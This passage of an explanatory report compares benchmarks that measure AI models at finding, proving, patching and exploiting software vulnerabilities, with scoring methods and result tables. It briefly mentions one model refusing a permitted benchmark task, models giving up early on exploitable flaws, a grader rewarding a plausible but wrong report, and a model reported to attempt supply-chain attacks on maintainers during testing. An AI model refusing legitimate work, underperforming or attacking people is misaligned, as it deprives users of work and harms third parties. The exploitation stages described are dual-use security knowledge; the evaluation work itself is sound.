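The models scored much lower on large repositories than on small ones. Averaged over all the models, file F1 was 0.598 for repositories under 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those over 10 megabytes, which made up nearly half the tasks. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same across repository sizes. A buyer with a large codebase should therefore expect much lower scores than a test on small projects suggests, but probably a similar ranking.

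The team tested no models from Anthropic or xAI, and none from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so the table gives little evidence of which developer leads now.

### The limits of labels taken from patches

A patch shows where the maintainers chose to fix a flaw. That location is useful to a defender and gives every evaluator the same answer key, but it is only a rough guide to where the flaw is. A maintainer could repair `read_name` by adding the length check inside the function or by rejecting long messages in the code that calls it. If the caller is in another file and the maintainer chose the second repair, an agent that names the file containing `read_name` scores zero.

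Large patches cause a different problem. About 15% of the tasks have ten or more files in the answer key, and some of those files may contain only changes that followed from the main repair. An agent that submits the one essential file out of ten has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its file F1 is 0.18, even though that answer would satisfy a developer who wanted to know where to start.

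The labels also cover only one flaw per task. The two most common classes in the benchmark, resource exhaustion and improper input validation, are broad, and a large project may well contain other examples that nobody has reported. If an agent reports one of these, its precision falls in the test before the fix, and the report counts as a false alarm in the test after it. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a patched repository is known to be free only of the recorded flaw. The 72% for GPT-5.5 is therefore an upper limit on its rate of truly false alarms in that test, and the score of 0.229 probably understates how often it found something real. Manual review would be needed to measure the size of the effect.

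### Why N-Day-Bench scores are so much higher

N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, also has models search real repositories for flaws from published advisories. The scores in its 13 April 2026 run were 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 80.1 for the open-weight GLM-5.1, 80.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (AI Beat, 2026). GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5.4, scored the equivalent of 22.9 out of 100 on the Cisco benchmark.

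An agent in N-Day-Bench has 24 commands instead of 15. The two tests also start the search differently. N-Day-Bench's creator says the models get some hints, although Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) describes the test as having none. Even a vague hint about location removes much of the work that the Cisco team set out to measure, for the same reason that models did better in Semgrep's test once they had only one function to read.

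N-Day-Bench also scores success differently. The model writes a report on the vulnerability, and a grader marks it. The marks must include partial credit, because the run had 47 cases and no whole number of passes out of 47 comes to 83.9%. A report can therefore earn marks for describing roughly the right problem, whereas the Cisco scoring gives nothing for a good description attached to the wrong file. Clauday mentions a complaint that Opus 4.6 received an excellent grade on a case where it failed to find the target file. If that is right, the grader rewarded a plausible account, possibly one the model had memorized in training.

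N-Day-Bench also had no equivalent of the patched repositories. AI Beat notes that the models never faced code without a vulnerability, so reporting a flaw every time would not have lowered their scores. The organisers accepted only 47 of the 1,000 advisories they scanned. If they favoured clear, self-contained cases, every score would be higher, but AI Beat raises this only as a possibility and could not confirm it.

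N-Day-Bench is still useful for comparing models under its own conditions, and it includes Claude, which the Cisco benchmark doesn't. But one case is worth 2.1 points, so GPT-5.4's four-point lead over Opus 4.6 is a difference of two cases in a single run. Gemini scored more than 11 points below Opus, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Winfunc designed the benchmark to change its cases every month, which helps against memorised answers but makes scores from different months harder to compare.

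### Counting everything a model finds in one application

A security team scanning its own software wants a list of all the flaws, whatever their class. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, built a test closer to that use. Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, describe how they took one open-source application as it stood before its maintainers fixed a large number of vulnerabilities. They chose 50 files as starting points and compiled a list of 231 flaws that people had judged to be real. Each model searches from those files in Vercel's own scanner, deepsec. Vercel published this table on 27 July 2026, with the median of three runs for each entry. These are 11 of its 25 rows:

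| Model and effort | Known flaws found | Precision | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 71 (30.7%) | 96.3% | 35.6 | $55.98 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 65 (28.1%) | 88.0% | 32.6 | $127.93 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 57 (24.7%) | 70.5% | 28.4 | $31.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | 53 (22.9%) | 81.2% | 26.8 | $24.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 49 (21.2%) | 94.3% | 25.1 | $17.95 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 41 (17.7%) | 95.5% | 21.2 | $43.42 |
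| Kimi K3, high | 34 (14.7%) | 77.1% | 17.6 | $12.38 |
| Grok 4.5, medium | 32 (13.9%) | 73.3% | 16.5 | $11.04 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 30 (13.0%) | 77.8% | 15.6 | $5.60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, medium | 22 (9.5%) | 80.0% | 11.6 | $10.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 13 (5.6%) | 81.3% | 6.9 | $7.56 |

The score is an F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight. With precision *P* and recall *R*, it is

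$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

At these levels of recall, precision hardly affects the score. If half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were false, its score would drop only from 35.6 to 33.3. Ubl and Dodds defend the weighting by arguing that a missed flaw stays unfixed, while a false report doesn't harm the code. A team that has to read the reports should look at the precision column separately.

GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had a precision of 95.5% in this table and 31.0% in the Cisco one. The biggest difference between the benchmarks is probably how they score unexpected findings. When a model reports a flaw that isn't on Vercel's list, a second model checks it, and the first model gets credit if the flaw is judged real. The Cisco scoring counts any file outside the patch as an error. Vercel's judge may be too generous, but the gap in precision supports the suspicion that many answers marked wrong on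 the Cisco benchmark identified real problems or were at least reasonable.

The searches also differed in depth. In the Cisco test, GPT-5.5 cost $141 for one pass through the 500 tasks on unpatched code, or about 28 cents per task, compared with $43.42 for a single application in this test. The Cisco score measures a brief search of an unfamiliar project. Even after the deeper search, the best model found fewer than a third of the known flaws.

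The models rank considerably differently by cost per known flaw found. Grok 4.5 at high effort cost about 19 cents per flaw, Kimi K3 36 cents, GPT-5.6 Sol 79 cents at xhigh and Opus 5 $1.97 at max. The cheaper models cost less mostly because they find fewer flaws, and later flaws are presumably harder to find than the first ones, so these averages don't show how much it would cost for Grok to find as many flaws as Sol.

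Some of the smaller differences look like noise. Grok 4.5 found slightly fewer flaws at high effort than at medium and cost half as much, when higher effort should find more and cost more. The only Gemini models in the full table are from the cheaper Flash lines, so the table doesn't show how Google's best model would do. Anthropic's Fable 5 is missing because it refused the task. Vercel keeps the application secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the list of 231 flaws.

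The ranking at the top also depends on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers access-control flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. People had reviewed every label in the four codebases. Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna 34.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.7%, Kimi K3 up to 24.4% and the standard Grok 4.6 20.0%. Sol, which came first in Vercel's test, found fewer flaws here than Opus and the cheaper Luna. These figures need some caution because Semgrep reports 144 confirmed flaws, and no whole number of flaws out of 144 rounds to 34.5%. Semgrep may have averaged several runs or scored some models on a different set.

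### Three models with three different lists

If the best models each find a quarter or a third of the flaws, it matters whether they find the same ones. Echo, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three projects with the same harness. According to the company's announcement, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models reported 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and one appeared in all three.

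Before filtering, the three models had eight findings in common, and only one of those remained after it. Agreement between models therefore can't safely replace checking the findings.

Not all of the 121 issues were confirmed as vulnerabilities. The models had rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 could be exploited but did much less damage than the model had said, and the exploits for the other 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the three models being compared, wrote the exploits. If it failed to exploit a real flaw that another model had found, that correct finding would look like a false alarm.

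Echo has not named the projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes them as two Java libraries from the Maven collection and one JavaScript package. Echo concludes that asking which single model is best is the wrong question. Echo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its product runs several models at once, but the conclusion could still be right.

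### Different strengths or chance

The overlap may be small because the models have different strengths. Smith describes a flaw, reported only by Mythos, that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. SRLabs, a security firm, also found that models reported different classes of flaw, with Claude strongest on a system's architecture and GLM-5 on tracing data through it.

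The other explanation is chance. An agent makes many decisions about what to open next, and the same model may choose differently on another run. Each of Echo's models ran only once per project, so GLM-5.3 might have opened the right file on a second attempt.

A short calculation shows how far chance alone could go. Imagine that Echo had run one model three times, and that each run had a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue. The probabilities that exactly one, two or three runs find it are

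$$3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{75}{216}, \qquad 3 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} = \tfrac{15}{216}, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{216}$$

If each of three runs had an independent one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, then out of 121 issues found at least once, about 99.7 would turn up in exactly one run, 19.9 in two and 1.3 in all three. Echo's counts were 100, 20 and 1, so chance remains a possible explanation. The match doesn't show that it is the right one, because the one-in-six figure is chosen to fit and models with different strengths could produce the same counts.

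If chance explains most of the disagreement between Echo's models, the calculation implies that two runs of the same model should share only one in 11 (9%) of the issues they find between them. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured this overlap for 24 combinations of model and harness, each run twice on one production codebase. It ranged from 35% to 83%. If running each of Echo's models twice gave a similar overlap, chance couldn't explain most of the disagreement between them.

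Repeated runs may not always produce similar results, however. Galea Curmi and Wilde used deepsec, which picks out suspicious files before the model starts, and two runs that begin with the same files are likely to end with similar lists. In Cloudflare's experience with its own scanning agent, one run finds only about half of the bugs that several runs find together, and the bugs it finds tend to be the simpler ones. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido in which ten models each had three attempts at 32 recent vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's attempts substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

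To settle the question, Echo could run each model five times on each project. If two runs of Mythos shared no more flaws than a run of Mythos and a run of Sol, chance would be enough to explain the result. If Mythos found a flaw in all five runs and Sol in none, the models would really differ on that flaw. Vidoc Security got a similar split in a smaller test, when it tried to reproduce Anthropic's finds with public models. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. If both models had an even chance on each run, a split like that would occur only once in 32 tests. But Opus 4.6 missed the same bug in all eight of Semgrep's full-file attempts, so even a consistent difference may hold only for one way of running the models.

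Whether a buyer should rerun one model or add a second depends on why the models disagree. In Echo's test, Mythos cost about $303, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and GLM-5.3 $22. Ten runs of Sol would therefore cost about as much as one run of Mythos, and they would find far more if chance explains most of the disagreement. If the models have different strengths, repeated runs of Sol would soon stop finding new flaws, and the money would be better spent on a second model.

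## Testing by proof: reproducing a flaw and repairing it

A human expert or a model judge has to check a written report that `read_name` overflows, and both can make mistakes. A message that crashes the program is better evidence because the evaluator can run the program on it and observe the crash, and anyone with the same program can repeat the run.

### How a sanitizer exposes a flaw

Many overflows don't crash the program. If the first byte of the message is 17, `read_name` writes a single byte past its 16-byte space. That byte may overwrite nothing important, so the program keeps running. Evaluators therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks to risky operations such as memory accesses. If the program then accesses memory out of bounds, it stops and prints the type of error and its location in the code.

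A sanitizer crash shows that the fault is real and that an input can reach it. Showing that an attacker could gain anything from the fault takes an exploit. A large program may also crash for some unrelated reason, so a crash doesn't show that the agent found the flaw it was looking for. CyberGym, the best-known benchmark of this kind, deals with this problem by running each input on two versions of the program.

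### CyberGym step by step

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. For each flaw it finds, OSS-Fuzz saves an input that triggers the flaw and keeps checking until the maintainers have fixed it. This gave the team 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines.

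In the standard version of the test, each task has four steps:

1. The agent receives the source code from just before the fix, a compiled copy of that version, and a description of the flaw. The description is typically about 24 words long and gives the type of flaw and its rough location.
2. The agent reads the code and writes a proof of concept, usually a small file for the program to open.
3. It submits the file, sees whether the program crashed, and revises the file until it succeeds or reaches its limit.
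4. The evaluator runs the file on the old version and on the fixed one. The agent passes only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

In one of the team's examples, an image program failed to check that one section of a file was at least five bytes long. GPT-4.1 found the function, learned the file format from a sample in the project, and built a tiny image with that section empty. The image didn't crash the program, but the program did crash after GPT-4.1 added one byte to the section.

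CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent receives at the start. The right-hand column shows GPT-4.1's success rate at each level.

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also the description | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a trace showing where the program crashes | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

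Almost all published scores are for Level 1, which resembles the work of a defender who has read a public advisory and wants to confirm the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours per vulnerability to do this. Level 0 is closer to the repository searches in the previous section, except that the agent must prove what it finds.

Under the rule in step 4, an input that crashes the fixed version counts as a failure, even though it may have exposed something new. In the team's runs, 759 inputs crashed the fixed version. Wang and colleagues investigated them and found nine previously unreported flaws and 18 cases where the maintainers' patch had not fully fixed the original problem.

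### From 12% to 98% in fifteen months

The first version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, June 2025) reported a best score of 11.9%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the open-source harness OpenHands. The published paper reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22.0% for GPT-5, which was run at high reasoning effort on a random fifth of the tasks. Anthropic then reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*.

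The big jump came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, from June, gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for its specialised version. Single models made little further progress over the summer. The higher scores since then have come from systems that security companies and universities built around one or more models. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists the August leaderboard. The first row below comes from TMTPost's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*, a news item of 11 September.

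| System | Builder | Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Cyber, with its own harness | Ant Group | 98.5% |
| AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

The scores above 90% are poor evidence about which model is best. AESIR's main model is Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in the bottom two rows, and about 30% of AESIR's proofs came from fuzzing and similar methods that use no language model. *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026) reports that the only model Whitzard calls is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model. The harness also makes a large difference to the same model's score. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in one harness and 84.0% in another (Tencent, 2026).

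TrendAI also developed AESIR over 60 rounds, so its 97% is not a first-attempt score. The system stores inputs that have worked and reuses them on related tasks. That is sensible for a product, but a customer with an unfamiliar codebase would start without most of those inputs.

### Why the last few points mean little

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 are 0.7 points apart, or about 11 tasks out of 1,507. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that CyberGym is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Its researchers looked at failed attempts and found that some were not the agent's fault. In some tasks, the description, patch and reference answer were inconsistent. In others, the sanitizer's output didn't match the recorded crash, or the harness interfered. The post doesn't count the faulty tasks, and depthfirst plans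 to publish details of its own alternative, so it has some interest in retiring CyberGym.

Other evidence supports the complaint, though. TrendAI mentions "dead tasks" that nobody can solve because parts of the test setup are missing. When Wang and colleagues checked 300 tasks by hand, 96% had an adequate description. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about 60 tasks in total have a poor one. Two systems have still scored above 96%, which is possible because an agent can pass without the description by fuzzing, or trying many inputs until one happens to crash the old version and not the new one.

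Among possible replacements, depthfirst recommends CyberGym-E2E, from the same Berkeley group. In each of its 920 tasks, drawn from 139 projects, an agent has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it.

### SEC-bench Pro and the choice of crash rule

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses harder targets, with 344 past vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to examine, what class of flaw to look for and what type of crash to expect, but gets no description of the flaw. It has 90 minutes, and the prompt forbids fuzzing. The agent only has to produce a proof of concept, whereas the original SEC-bench (2025) also had a patching task.

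Lee and colleagues run each input on three versions of the software: the vulnerable one, the fixed one and the latest one. A language model then reads the crash reports and decides whether the input triggered the right flaw. The team checked its decisions by hand and found a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. They also calculated what two simpler rules would have given. These are the results for the 103 flaws in V8:

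| System | Any crash counts | Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 42 | 17 | 23 |

The two systems look equal under the middle rule, but the judge credits GPT-5.5 with more than twice as many flaws as Opus. Across all the systems and targets, the middle rule rejected 204 of 464 valid results. This is because it requires the fixed version to finish without any error, and a patched browser engine may well reject a malicious script with a harmless error message. Sometimes the patched version still crashes because of a closely related bug. CyberGym's similar rule forbids only a sanitizer crash on the fixed version, so it should reject fewer valid results.

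GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 tasks, GPT-5.4 39%, Opus 4.6 31% and the open-weight GLM-5 4%. Opus's lower score was due in large part to the 90-minute limit, which it reached on 208 tasks. Among the runs it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. Those may have been the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that Opus would have beaten GPT-5.5 with more time. The team used Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, because guardrails blocked the newer ones.

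For newer models, the available scores come from the developer. OpenAI reports 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its table has no SEC-bench Pro figures for Claude or Gemini, so readers can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with those competitors. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the academic results. Neowin, citing OpenAI's June announcement, gives 63.1% for GPT-5.5, nearly five points above what Lee and colleagues measured, and OpenAI's table for Astra uses each model's best result at any effort setting.

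### How to grade a repair, and how a bad patch can pass

A repair is harder to grade than a proof of concept because the grader has to confirm that the flaw is gone and that the program still works. Graders usually combine several checks, since a faulty repair can pass any one of them.

The simplest check is to rebuild the program with the patch and run the proof of concept again. Suppose the proof for `read_name` is a message whose first byte is 200. A patch that rejects only lengths above 100 would stop that message, but a message with a first byte of 40 would still overflow the 16-byte space. Human maintainers make subtler versions of this mistake. CyberGym reports 18 incomplete patches, all of which stopped the original input but left another way to trigger the same flaw.

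A second check is to run the project's own tests. These show whether the patch has broken something, but only if they cover the code in question. If `read_name` returned immediately without copying anything, it would no longer overflow or do its job, yet the patch would pass if no test ever sent a name. Tests written for ordinary behaviour are also a poor check on security. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, from the software security company Endor Labs, describes a benchmark for coding agents in which a change gets one mark for passing the functional tests and another only if it also passes hidden security tests. *Recall, Not Reasoning*, an earlier post on the same benchmark, reports a persistent gap between the two marks. The company also found a few errors in both directions in its own security scoring, which had relied on counting tests.

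The grader's remaining option is to run the patched code and the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has never seen and check that they behave the same way. For `read_name`, a message with a first byte of 40 and one with an ordinary name would expose both bad patches. This test is only as good as the inputs chosen, and a good patch can fail if it handles some harmless case differently from the maintainers' version.

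A person or a model can also judge the patch by reading it. A reader would quickly spot a function that no longer does anything. But a length check with the wrong limit looks much like a correct one, and a judge who treats the maintainers' fix as the only right answer may reject a valid repair made in the calling code. The high accuracy of the SEC-bench Pro judge doesn't carry over to patches, since that judge had crash reports to work from.

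Agents did well at repair quite early. Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *BountyBench* (2025) tested agents on 40 flaws that had earned their finders a cash reward. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code 87.5%, a difference of one flaw. Codex CLI exploited only 32.5% and Claude Code 57.5%. Each repair task concerned a known flaw, so the agents didn't have to search for one first.

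### CyberBench results by developer

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests both skills on more recent flaws of the same kind as CyberGym's. In 60 tasks, the agent has to produce a crashing input without a description of the bug. In another 56, it receives a crashing input and the sanitizer's report and has to repair the code. A patch passes if the program compiles, the input no longer triggers the error, and the program behaves like the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. Every model runs in the same simple harness.

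Case studies published by Vals AI show both the strength and the limits of this grading. For a flaw in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed the code near the symptom and failed the security check, while GPT-5.5 passed by fixing the cause in a different file. For a flaw in smartcard software, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and a DeepSeek model all passed with small local patches, though the maintainers had made a broader fix in two other files. The small patches may be good, but the test can't rule out that they left problems that the broader fix solved.

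These are some of the 48 entries in the table of 5 November:

| Developer | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | 78.0% | $1.34 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | $3.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 76.3% | $0.13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | $1.84 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | $5.11 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.8% | $1.96 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.5% | $1.25 |
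| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 74.6% | $4.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.4% | $4.01 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.4% | $2.85 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 71.0% | $2.95 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 69.5% | $8.54 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 75.2% | $2.13 |

A model listed as Wonder came first with 80.4%. One task is worth a little under a point, so the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are within about three tasks of each other, which is weak evidence for ranking them. xAI's best model is about eight tasks behind the highest-scoring of those three. Prices differ much more. GPT-6 Luna costs about a fortieth as much per task as Gemini 4 Argon and scores less than two points lower.

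GPT-6 Astra's 41.1% looks strange next to its 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and OpenAI says that the Astra it released to the public refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. The arithmetic fits this explanation. The published scores match an equal average of the two halves of the test, so a model with 46 repairs out of 56 and no crashing inputs at all would score

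$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{46}{56} + \frac{0}{60}\right) = 41.07\%$$

This is exactly Astra's score. Other combinations give the same total, but the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also consistent with producing no crashing inputs. If this reading is right, Astra repaired 82% of the flaws it was asked to repair, and its overall score barely measures its ability to find one. The two entries for Claude Opus 5.5 probably differ for a similar reason, since CVP appears to mark access for verified security users.

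### When to use these tests

Proof-based tests suit a team that maintains software in C or C++, especially one that already receives more reports than it can check. An agent that turns a report into a crashing input saves that team hours of work, and Level 1 of CyberGym measures a very similar skill. A low score there is still a reason to reject a model, but a harder or newer test is more useful for choosing between models that all score above 80%.

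The results carry over poorly to other kinds of software. CyberGym covers memory-safety flaws because sanitizers can detect them automatically. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoice, no memory error occurs and nothing crashes, so only someone who knows the site's rules can tell that it's wrong. An evaluator therefore has to write a separate check for each such flaw. This helps explain why BountyBench, which covers nine of the ten main categories of web risk, has 40 flaws, while CyberGym has 1,507.

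The order of the models can change too. On BB Arena (2026), a set of 100 web and API exercises, Claude Opus 5 solved 22, Grok 4.6 solved 21 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. On CyberBench, Sol led with 76.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 67.7% and Opus 5 at 65.4%. The two benchmarks differ in more than the kind of flaw, since BB Arena gives the agent no source code, and refusals may have lowered some of the CyberBench scores. But Opus 5 also beat Sol in Semgrep's test on access-control flaws, where the models could read the code.

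A buyer who has built a private test set from recent patches can also use it to test repair, if each flaw comes with several different inputs that trigger it. The evaluator gives the agent one input and keeps the others to check whether the patch removed the flaw or only blocked the input the agent had seen. A developer who knows the code should then read the patches that pass.

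## Testing exploitation and attacks on simulated networks

A message that crashes a program proves a flaw is real, but an attacker who can only crash `read_name` can't read a company's files or move to another machine. Evaluators test those further abilities with exploitation benchmarks and cyber ranges.

### Crashing a program and controlling it

A sender can crash `read_name` by overwriting enough memory, but to control the program, the sender has to change a particular value in a particular way while the program keeps running. This requires knowing the program's memory layout, which modern operating systems change every time the program starts. A compiler can also add a secret value that the program checks before it uses nearby data. If an overflow has changed the secret value, the program crashes instead of giving the sender control.

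Exploit writers gain control in stages, for example by first learning where things are in memory and then finding a way to change a location of their choice. Some flaws never give an attacker control, however skilled the attacker is, so a perfect score may be impossible on a benchmark made from real flaws.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, scored these stages separately. They chose 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and left the defences of a normal release switched on. One of these is the V8 sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's data. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the maintainers' patch, so it doesn't have to find anything. It can earn 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers:

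| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug | 3 |
| 3 | It can read or change memory inside the sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 (highest) | It can redirect the program and run code of its own | 2 |

Software checks every capability, with no human or model as judge. To test whether an agent can read memory, for instance, the checker hides a random number in memory and compares it with what the agent's program returns. It runs the test three times, with new values and a new memory layout each time. The agent gets credit only if it passes all three, so an address that worked once by luck, or that the model remembers from a published exploit, is not enough.

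Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per bug. The table counts the bugs on which a model reached each stage in at least one run. The figures come from the study's main arm, in which every model used the same plain harness. Two other arms added coaching or used a developer's own tool.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
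| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering crashes, with 27 bugs to Mythos Preview's 37. But in the main arm, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none, a difference that a benchmark measuring only crashes would have missed. The order of the models below Mythos Preview also depends on the stage, since Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer bugs than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 but gained control inside the sandbox on more of them. None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the main arm, and only GPT-5.5 did so in any arm, on one bug.

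More turns would probably not have helped the public models much, since their failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit and many ended before it. The kind of bug mattered more. Public models got furthest on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, and rarely even caused a crash when the flaw was in V8's compiler. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds, but cost an average of $204 per run, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. On its 18 bugs, it typically succeeded in two out of three runs.

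Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) credit Mythos Preview with 21 bugs instead of 18 because they combined the main arm with the coached one, giving the model six runs per bug instead of three. Both numbers are correct, but only the 18 is comparable with the zeros in the table.

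The percentages on the public ExploitBench leaderboard give the average fraction of capabilities a model reaches, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model that earned 8 of the 16 capabilities on every bug would score 50% without ever running its own code. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, which means that it ran its own code on every bug. The original set can therefore no longer separate the strongest models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with newer bugs.

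### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-on to CyberGym, covers far more flaws but records only success or failure. It contains 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw, so the test covers only turning a crash into control of the target. To succeed, the agent must obtain a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A model judge then checks that the agent used the intended vulnerability rather than an easier one.

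The main results are for one attempt of up to two hours, with the developers' safeguards and the software's standard defences turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the software's defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
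| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, both with and without defences. The defences stopped most of the exploits, including all those from the bottom four models. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw wasn't exploitable and gave up. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same.

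The gap between the top two models depends on whether captures count only when the model exploited the intended vulnerability. Counting every captured flag narrows the gap to 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 got in through a different flaw 90 times. The stricter count is better for judging how dangerous one reported flaw is, but the total is better for judging the threat from attackers, who will use any flaw that works.

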